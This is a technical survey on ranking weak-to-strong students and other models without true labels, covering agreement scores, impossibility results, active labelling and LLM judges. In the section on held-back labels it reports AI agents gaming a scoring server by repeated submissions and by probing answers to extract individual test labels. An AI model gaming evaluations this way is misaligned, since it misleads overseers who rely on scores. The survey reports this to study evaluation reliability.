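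In a simulated task with 4,096 training examples, five learners all had a training error of 0.1%, but their excess error, the error beyond that of the best possible classifier, ranged from 0.1 to 13.1 percentage points. Expressed information ranked all five correctly. On 15 real datasets with label noise, using five seeds each, choosing by expressed information gave 60% less regret than choosing by accuracy on a held-out set and 44% less than two-fold cross-validation. It did about as well as five-fold cross-validation with a quarter of the computation.

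Random noise in the labels, like a teacher's random mistakes, shrinks the differences between models' accuracies on those labels, which makes the models harder to rank. Expressed information avoids this problem because it compares predictions with each other.

Entropy can't detect a mistake that nearly every training sample produces. It is 0.29 bits whether 95% of samples lead to the right answer on an item or to the same wrong answer. Nikolaou finds that the score fails when some candidates underfit or when the label noise is asymmetric, meaning that some kinds of label are wrong more often than others. The study proposes remedies for both cases, including switching to noise-corrected validation when the noise looks asymmetric.

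A weak teacher's systematic mistakes are likely to cause the same failure, as they do for disagreement between seeds. The 60% reduction in regret is therefore good evidence that disagreement scores work when labels are randomly wrong, but weak evidence that they work for students of a teacher with consistent misconceptions.

### Variants of one model

*NEX* (2026) uses models closer to those in weak-to-strong selection. It ranks variants of language models, many made by merging other models, using a score based on which neurons activate while a model reasons through a problem. The evaluation covers 20 pairings of a model series with a benchmark, so it avoids comparing unrelated models.

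On average, the score had a linear correlation of 0.78 with accuracy and a selection regret of 2.7 points. A version that credited all active neurons, rather than only those that first became active during an exploratory phase of the reasoning, had a correlation of 0.67 and a regret of 3.8 points. Between 40 and 60 unlabeled problems were enough for nearly the best results.

If a developer's students are within 3 points of each other in accuracy, a regret of 2.7 points could be no better than that of a random pick. How good that regret is for these variants depends on how much their accuracies differ. An audit would settle this by reporting the regret of a random pick for each series.

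*TPV* (2025) tests the ranking of hyperparameter settings more directly. It trains image networks of several sizes with each of five combinations of weight decay, dropout and label smoothing, then ranks the combinations by an estimate of how much a model's predictions would vary. Within each architecture, this ranking was consistent with the ranking by test cross-entropy, provided training loss was low.

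Holding the architecture fixed is the right way to do this comparison, and a random order of five combinations has only a 1 in 120 chance of matching the true one. However, cross-entropy depends on confidence as well as accuracy, and label smoothing changes confidence directly, so the result doesn't establish that the score would rank the same five combinations by accuracy.

### How held-back labels wear out

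Held-back labels are trustworthy only if nobody uses them repeatedly for selection. For example, Wen and colleagues describe in detail how the agents in Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers exploited the scoring.

The task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer, with a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion. The human researchers tuned four existing methods for seven days, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, or 800 hours summed across agents. They could not see the test labels, but they could submit predictions to the server as often as they liked and get back a PGR.

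With unlimited scoring, a test set becomes a validation set. One agent trained students with many random seeds, kept the highest-scoring student, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Some of the gain may be real, since some seeds produce better students, but some is luck on the particular test items.

Suppose 100 students are all exactly 80% accurate, the test has 1,000 items, and half the noise variance is common to all the students. The noise that differs between students then has a standard deviation of 0.9 points, so the highest of the 100 scores would be about 2.2 points too high on average, by luck alone. If the ceiling is 10 points above the teacher, this error adds 0.22 to the PGR, nearly as much as the human baseline's entire PGR. Anthropic's test set and the gap between its models may be different sizes, so this is not an estimate of how much luck contributed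 to the 0.97.

The agents also extracted individual labels. An agent could change its answer to a single test item and see whether the PGR rose or fell. The agents did this for the five items they were least sure of. Wen and colleagues report that limiting submissions prevented such tricks only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

They therefore tested two of the methods on new datasets for checking mathematics and code, allowing only the hyperparameters to change. The top-scoring method worked on both, though less well on code. The other method worked on mathematics but failed on code, probably because it relies on what the student can do without training, and the student was much weaker at code.

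At production scale, Anthropic tried a method with a PGR of 0.78 instead of the top-scoring one. This method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and combines that estimate with the base model's own preferences. It improved Claude Sonnet 4's performance by half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they had not drawn out the base model's preferences well enough.

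The experiment ranked methods by their scored PGR throughout and did not audit any label-free estimator. One method with a PGR of 0.93 trained its students on the swap-consistency score described earlier, but the researchers knew the method was good only from its PGR. Researchers could still use the agents' records to audit label-free estimators by removing runs that had exploited the server, computing label-free scores from the saved predictions, and comparing those scores with the recorded PGRs.

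Reusing the same labels to compare many estimators can also make one look good by chance. In the audit with 20 tasks and ten configurations per task, the best of 35 independent estimators with no ranking ability would have an average rho of about 0.16 across tasks. This is a reason to keep some tasks out of the audit until the best estimator has been chosen.

### Head-to-head results

The table lists results where at least two estimators, or two versions of one, ranked the same candidates. None of the candidates are weak-to-strong students. Values can be compared within a study but not between studies, because the studies use different measures and their candidates' accuracies are spread differently. Where Musgrave and colleagues have two values, the first is for Office31 and OfficeHome and the second is for DomainNet126.

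| Estimator | Candidates ranked | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation accuracy (Musgrave and colleagues) | Domain-adaptation checkpoints | Weighted rho | 0.87 and 0.76 |
| Nuclear norm, target only (Musgrave and colleagues) | The same checkpoints | Weighted rho | 0.57 and 0.83 |
| Entropy, target only (Musgrave and colleagues) | The same checkpoints | Weighted rho | 0.44 and 0.65 |
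| SND, target only (Musgrave and colleagues) | The same checkpoints | Weighted rho | −0.86 and −0.92 |
| Validation accuracy on the training dataset (Sun and colleagues) | 280 re-identification models | Rho | 0.32 |
| Accuracy on the best other labeled dataset (Sun and colleagues) | The same models | Rho | 0.82 |
| Expressed information (Nikolaou) | Models trained on noisy labels, 15 datasets | Regret compared with held-out noisy labels | 60% lower |
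| Expressed information (Nikolaou) | The same models | Regret compared with two-fold cross-validation | 44% lower |
| Neuron score (*NEX*) | Language model variants, 20 series–benchmark pairs | Linear correlation; regret | 0.78; 2.7 points |
| Neuron score crediting all active neurons (*NEX*) | The same variants | Linear correlation; regret | 0.67; 3.8 points |
| Nuclear norm (*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*) | Image classifiers | Rho | 0.88 |
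| Average confidence (*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*) | The same classifiers | Rho | 0.66 |
| Maximum negative log-likelihood (Tu and colleagues) | Multimodal models | Rho, ignoring sign | 0.76 |
| Average thresholded confidence (Tu and colleagues) | The same models | Rho, ignoring sign | 0.63 |

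## What unlabeled data cannot decide, and what a few labels add

None of the estimators compared so far ranks models well in every setting. Better ones may be possible, but no estimator can rank models correctly in every case without labels. Li and Cai prove that the true order of two students can reverse while everything a developer can observe without labels stays the same. They also identify the missing information, which a modest number of true labels can supply.

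### The missing term

Li and Cai measure error as in the misfit theorem, by the average squared difference from the truth. Let s₁ and s₂ be the predictions of two students and f the true values. Here ‖s‖² means the average of s² over the inputs, and ⟨f, s⟩ the average of f × s. Expanding the square gives

error of student 1 = ‖s₁‖² − 2⟨f, s₁⟩ + ‖f‖²

The last term is the same for both students, so it cancels when one error is subtracted from the other:

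error of student 1 − error of student 2 = ‖s₁‖² − ‖s₂‖² − 2⟨f, s₁ − s₂⟩

The first two terms depend only on the students' predictions, so the developer can measure them as precisely as she likes from unlabeled items. She needs labels to measure the last term, which depends on how the truth varies with the difference between the two students' predictions. This term is a single number for each pair of students, and m − 1 such numbers are enough to compare any two of m students.

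### Two worlds that look the same

In Li and Cai's main example, an input consists of three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each +1 or −1. One teacher predicts 2u + z + v and the other predicts −2u + z − v. The students' representation contains u and z but not v, so the two students predict s₁ = 2u + z and s₂ = −2u + z. The true value is u/2 + v in one possible world and −(u/2 + v) in the other.

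The average square of au + bz + cv is a² + b² + c². In the first world, student 1 is off by 1.5u + z − v, so its average squared error is 2.25 + 1 + 1 = 4.25.

| | Error if the truth is u/2 + v | Error if the truth is −(u/2 + v) |
|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Student 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Teacher 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Teacher 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |

The inputs, the weak labels and the students' predictions are identical in the two worlds, so any label-free estimator gives each student the same score in both. If it ranks one student higher, that ranking is wrong in one of the worlds. Misfit is 1 for both students, so it doesn't distinguish them. Picking at random has an average regret of 2, and no rule without labels can guarantee less in both worlds.

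Knowing how much each student improves on its teacher would not be enough to rank the students either. In the first world, student 2 beats its teacher by 3 and student 1 is worse than its teacher by 1, yet student 1 is the better student.

Li and Cai give a second example with more reasonable teachers. One could object that no one would use the first pair, because always predicting 0 would have an error of only 1.25 and, in each world, one teacher's labels tend to have the wrong sign. In the second example, the truth is u + v + 2z in one world and u + v − 2z in the other. One teacher can represent only u and the other only v, and each predicts the feature it can represent. Each does as well as its features allow, with an error of 5, compared with 6 for always predicting 0. Each student has a single feature, u − v + 2z. The two students' errors are 4.83 and 7.5 in the first world, and they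 swap in the second. The developer could therefore know exactly how both teachers learned and how accurate they are, and still not know which student to keep.

She may do better by not choosing. For squared error, the average of two students' predictions satisfies

error of the average = average of the two errors − ¼‖s₁ − s₂‖²

She can measure the last term without labels, so she knows how much lower the error from averaging is than the expected error from a random pick. In the first example, the average prediction is z, and its error is 2.25 in both worlds, lower than either student's. In the second example, averaging gives an error of 6, only slightly below the 6.17 expected from a random pick.

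### Assumptions that restore the order

A developer who knows something about her teachers can sometimes determine the order without labels. Li and Cai analyze three kinds of knowledge.

The first is knowledge of how the teachers were trained. Suppose each teacher learned from unlimited true data by a known linear method, such as ridge regression on known features. Together, the teachers' predictions determine the truth except for a hidden part that none of them can represent. Without further assumptions about the truth, the unlabeled data determine all comparisons between students exactly when every student's predictions have the same component in this hidden part. In the second example, the hidden part is z. Student 1's predictions contain z/3 and student 2's contain −z/3, so which student ranks higher depends on the sign of z in the truth. Nobody has equations like these for the training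 of real language models.

The second is a rough guess at the truth, with a limit on how far off the guess can be. As in the proof of the misfit theorem, the two students' predictions can be treated as points, and the better student is the one closer to the truth. If the guess is closer to student 1, and its distance to the boundary halfway between the students exceeds the largest possible error in the guess, student 1 must be better. The limit has to come from outside knowledge. Agreement among teachers can't establish it, because they may all share the same error.

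The third resembles the independence condition that Parisi and colleagues used for classifiers. Under it, each teacher's labels are a multiple of the truth plus an error that is uncorrelated with the predictions of students trained on the other teachers' labels. With at least three teachers, the correlations between each teacher's labels and the predictions of the other teachers' students then determine the missing terms for all students, up to one common scale factor. A developer can estimate this factor from a few true labels, and the number needed doesn't grow with the number of teachers. If the students' predictions have the same average square, only the sign of the factor matters for the ranking, and a developer who is confident that the teachers' labels rise with the truth already knows the sign.

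This condition is usually stated as requiring that the teachers' errors be uncorrelated with each other and with the truth. That is not sufficient, because training changes the errors, and students can end up with correlated errors even when their teachers' errors were uncorrelated. A developer also cannot verify the condition with unlabeled data, and teachers that share misconceptions are likely to violate it.

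### How far the theorem reaches

Li and Cai assume that one fixed linear training rule produces every student. Training on an equal mixture of two teachers' labels then gives exactly the average of the students trained on each teacher's labels separately. This holds for a linear final layer on a frozen model, with or without a ridge penalty, and for gradient descent that starts from zero and stops at a time fixed in advance.

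Fine-tuning a whole network generally breaks this rule, because the representation changes in response to the labels. Retuning breaks it even for linear models. If the developer chooses a new penalty or stopping time for each label mixture, the training procedure depends on the labels, and the student trained on a mixture is no longer the same mixture of the students trained on each set of labels.

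The negative result doesn't need this assumption. The formula for the difference in error is algebra and applies to any two trained students, including checkpoints of a fine-tuned language model. The unlabeled data also never include the true labels, however complicated the training. But the conditions under which knowledge of the teachers is enough to recover the correct order may not hold without the assumption.

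The theory covers squared error rather than accuracy. It extends to the Brier score for predicted probabilities, but a better Brier score, like a better cross-entropy, doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. All of Li and Cai's experiments are synthetic.

### The price of the missing term in labels

True labels make the missing term easy to estimate: multiply each label by the difference between the students' predictions on that item, and average over the labeled items. Li and Cai use such estimates to choose how much weight to give each teacher. The expected excess error over the best weighting is at most

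(number of independent differences between students) × (bound on the average squared label) / (number of labels)

Five teachers give at most four independent differences. If the labels are +1 or −1, 400 labels keep the expected excess below 4/400, or 0.01, regardless of the size of the student's representation.

A random sample of labeled items can miss rare kinds, though. If one kind makes up 1% of the inputs, a random sample of 100 contains none of it 37% of the time. The students may differ mainly on that kind, and more unlabeled data would not replace the missing labels.

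A developer with true labels could also train on them directly. In one of Li and Cai's simulations, a well-tuned model trained only on true labels overtook weak supervision with a few dozen labels, or a few hundred if the developer knew the teachers' training rules. That simulation favors direct training because a few features explain most of the target. On harder targets, weak supervision stays ahead up to a larger number of labels.

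### Labeling only the items on which students differ

On a yes-or-no task, only the items on which two students differ can affect their order. The earlier formula for a student and its teacher also gives the accuracy gap between two students. If they differ on 8% of items and student 1 is right on 55% of those, student 1 is more accurate by 8 × (2 × 0.55 − 1) = 0.8 percentage points. The developer can measure the 8% without labels, but not the 55%.

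Detecting this difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 780 labels on differing items. If the developer labels random items instead, she needs about 9,800, because 92% of those labels don't help determine the order. The table shows the same calculation for larger gaps.

| Share of differing items on which student 1 is right | Accuracy gap (points) | Labels on differing items | Labels on random items |
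|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.8 | 780 | 9,800 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 190 | 2,400 |
| 70% | 3.2 | 47 | 580 |

Choosing the better of two students takes far fewer labels than proving that it is better. With 99 labels on items the students answer differently, a developer who keeps the student that is right more often on those items picks the better one 84% of the time, even for the 0.8-point gap. Her expected regret is about 0.13 points, compared with 0.4 for a coin toss.

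These labels don't measure how accurate either student is, because they leave out the 92% of items on which the two agree. If she also needs to know whether either student is good enough to use, she has to label a random sample of items. On tasks with more than two possible answers, both students can be wrong on an item where they disagree, so some of the labels won't help rank them.

### Choosing among many students

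Twenty students form 190 pairs, and labeling the items on which each pair disagrees separately would waste labels. Active model selection chooses the next item to label so that its label separates as many of the remaining candidates as possible.

Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024), in *All models are wrong, some are useful*, describe a method called Model Selector that needs only each model's answers. It starts by giving every model the same probability of being the best, and assumes that the best model gets any item wrong with probability ε. It then repeats three steps:

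1. For each unlabeled item, calculate how uncertain the identity of the best model would be, on average, after learning the item's label.
2. Ask a person to label the item that would leave the least uncertainty.
3. Multiply the probability of each model that was right by 1 − ε and of each model that was wrong by ε, then rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

When the labeling budget runs out, the method returns the model with the highest accuracy on the labeled items.

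With ε = 0.1, a single label raises the likelihood of a model that predicted it correctly, relative to one that didn't, by a factor of nine. Okanovic and colleagues found that this can put too much weight on each label, and that larger values of ε tend to work better. They choose ε without true labels by testing the procedure on labels based on the models' predictions.

They tested the method on more than 1,500 models in 18 collections. It needed up to 94% fewer labels than the best competing method to find the best model, and up to 72% fewer to find one within one percentage point of its accuracy. The chosen items are also guaranteed to be nearly as informative as possible, but only under the simple error model with a single ε, in which the best model's mistakes are independent across items.

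*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) uses a richer model of how classifiers, categories and items are related. The method treats agreement among the candidate classifiers as evidence about the true labels and updates its estimates as real labels arrive. On 26 benchmark tasks, it needed over 70% fewer labels to find the best model than the previous best method.

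Sometimes items arrive one at a time, and the developer has to decide immediately whether to request a label. *Online Active Model Selection for Pre-trained Classifiers* (2020) gives a method for this case and bounds the number of labels it requests and the quality of the model it returns. The quality bounds match those of methods that use every label, up to a constant factor. Competing methods often needed up to 2.5 times as many labels to reach the same accuracy.

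All three methods were designed for collections of existing classifiers, which probably differ more than students of one teacher do. But shared mistakes should matter less here than for agreement scores. A mistake that every student copies lowers all their accuracies equally, so their order doesn't change. The danger is greater when most students copy a mistake and a few don't, because a method that relies on the consensus may at first favor the copiers. It then needs labels on those items to correct this.

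### Combining true labels with unlabeled items

In active selection, unlabeled items serve mainly as a pool to choose from. They can also contribute to the accuracy estimates themselves.

*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) does this by looking for clusters in the classifiers' scores. Each item has one score from every classifier, and the method fits a statistical model in which each true class produces its own cluster. The labeled items help identify which cluster belongs to each class. The method then gives every unlabeled item a probability for each possible label and computes accuracy as if the missing labels were drawn from these probabilities.

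Shanmugam and colleagues estimated performance from 20, 50 or 100 labeled items and 1,000 unlabeled ones. Their errors were on average 5.1 times smaller than with the labeled items alone, and 2.4 times smaller than with the next best method. They also prove that the error shrinks as unlabeled data accumulate, but the proof covers only the case of two classes whose scores follow bell-shaped distributions.

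Their study measures the error of each estimate, not whether the estimates rank the classifiers correctly. With weak-to-strong students, the method has the same risk as agreement scores, because the clouds may correspond to the teacher's labels instead of the true ones. Twenty true labels could easily be too few to correct a pattern in a thousand unlabeled items.

Prediction-powered inference avoids this risk by using true labels to correct automatic ones. To compare two students on the items where they differ, score each item +1 if student 1 is right and −1 if student 2 is right. The estimate is

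average score by automatic labels on all differing items + average of (true score − automatic score) on the labeled ones

Suppose the weak teacher supplies the automatic labels and agrees with student 1 on 40% of the items where the students differ, for an average score of −0.2. On a random sample with true labels, the true scores average 0.3 higher than the teacher's. Adding this difference gives a corrected average of 0.1, which means student 1 is right on 55% of differing items. The correction removes the teacher's bias however bad its labels are, as long as the labeled items are a random sample.

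In this basic form, it also saves labels only if the teacher is right on more than about three quarters of the items where the students differ. The correction is 0 where the teacher is right and +2 or −2 where it is wrong, so its variance is about four times the share of these items the teacher gets wrong. To save labels, that variance must be lower than the variance of the true scores, which is about 1. The teacher may well be less accurate than this requires, since students often differ because one copied a mistake and the other didn't.

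Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, use labels to certify settings instead of ranking them. The developer sets a maximum acceptable error rate. For each setting, she tests the hypothesis that its true error rate is above the maximum, and she keeps the setting only if she can reject that hypothesis. A correction for multiple tests limits the chance that she keeps any setting whose true error rate is above the maximum.

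Suppose she tests 20 settings on 500 labeled items, with a maximum error rate of 25% and a 5% chance of certifying any bad setting. With a standard test (Hoeffding's inequality) and the simplest correction for multiple tests, a setting passes only if its measured error rate is below about 17%. Several settings may pass, and the procedure doesn't establish which of them is best. Unlike a ranking, though, it tests whether the chosen student is good enough.

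Farzaneh and Simeone also combine this approach with prediction-powered inference when true labels are scarce. They study settings that a developer can change after training, such as a language model's sampling temperature. The same tests would apply to a list of trained students, as long as the developer fixes the list before looking at the labels.

### When nobody can supply trustworthy labels

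Weak-to-strong experiments imitate a future in which people may be unable to tell which of two students is right. They could ask a language model to judge, but asking it repeatedly adds little. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open-weight models judge whether responses agreed with reference answers, ten times per item under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 judgments. On the balanced half of their data, the ten judgments of an item were so strongly correlated that they carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. At those correlations, even an unlimited number of judgments would carry no more information than two independent ones.

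An imperfect judge can still order two students correctly if its mistakes don't favor either of them. Suppose student 1 is right on 55% of the items where the two students' answers differ, and the judge picks the right student 70% of the time, whichever student that is. The judge then picks student 1 on 0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.3, or 52%, of these items. The order is right, but detecting it takes about 4,900 judgments on separate items instead of 780 true labels.

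A judge that favors one student's kind of mistake is worse, even if it is more accurate overall. Suppose the judge sides with student 2 on 95% of the items where student 2 is right, and on 30% of the items where student 1 is right. It picks the right student 81% of the time. But it sides with student 2 on 0.45 × 0.95 + 0.55 × 0.3, or 59%, of differing items, so student 2 appears better. More judgments would only make the developer more confident in the wrong order. This could easily happen if the judge, or a human expert, shares the weak teacher's misconceptions and one student has copied them. Li and Cai make the same point about regression. If the labels have an unknown bias that varies with the input, we can learn only the sum of the truth and that bias from them.

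Statistical models of the judge's errors don't remove this problem. Zhang and Martinez estimate a judge's error rates from repeated judgments alone, but they have to assume that it accepts correct responses more often than incorrect ones. If a judge does the opposite, the model classifies correct responses as incorrect and incorrect ones as correct. Some true labels remove the need for this assumption. But if the judge accepts correct and incorrect responses at nearly the same rate, these labels improve the estimated share of correct responses but not the classification of the unlabeled items.

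It may therefore be better to spend the available effort on a few items. One judgment from an expert who is always right about which student is correct is worth about six from the unbiased 70% judge. If two students differ on 800 of 10,000 unlabeled items, the developer could choose 99 of the 800 at random and investigate each one thoroughly, by running code, checking a proof or waiting for an outcome.

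If even that is impossible, she can still limit how much accuracy she gives up, because the accuracy gap between two students is never larger than their disagreement rate. Suppose student A differs from B on 4% of items and from C on 5%, while B and C differ on 8%. If she keeps A, she ends up at most 5 points below the most accurate of the three, compared with up to 8 points if she keeps B or C. Choosing this way favors the student most like the others, so she may well keep one that has copied the teacher's mistakes.
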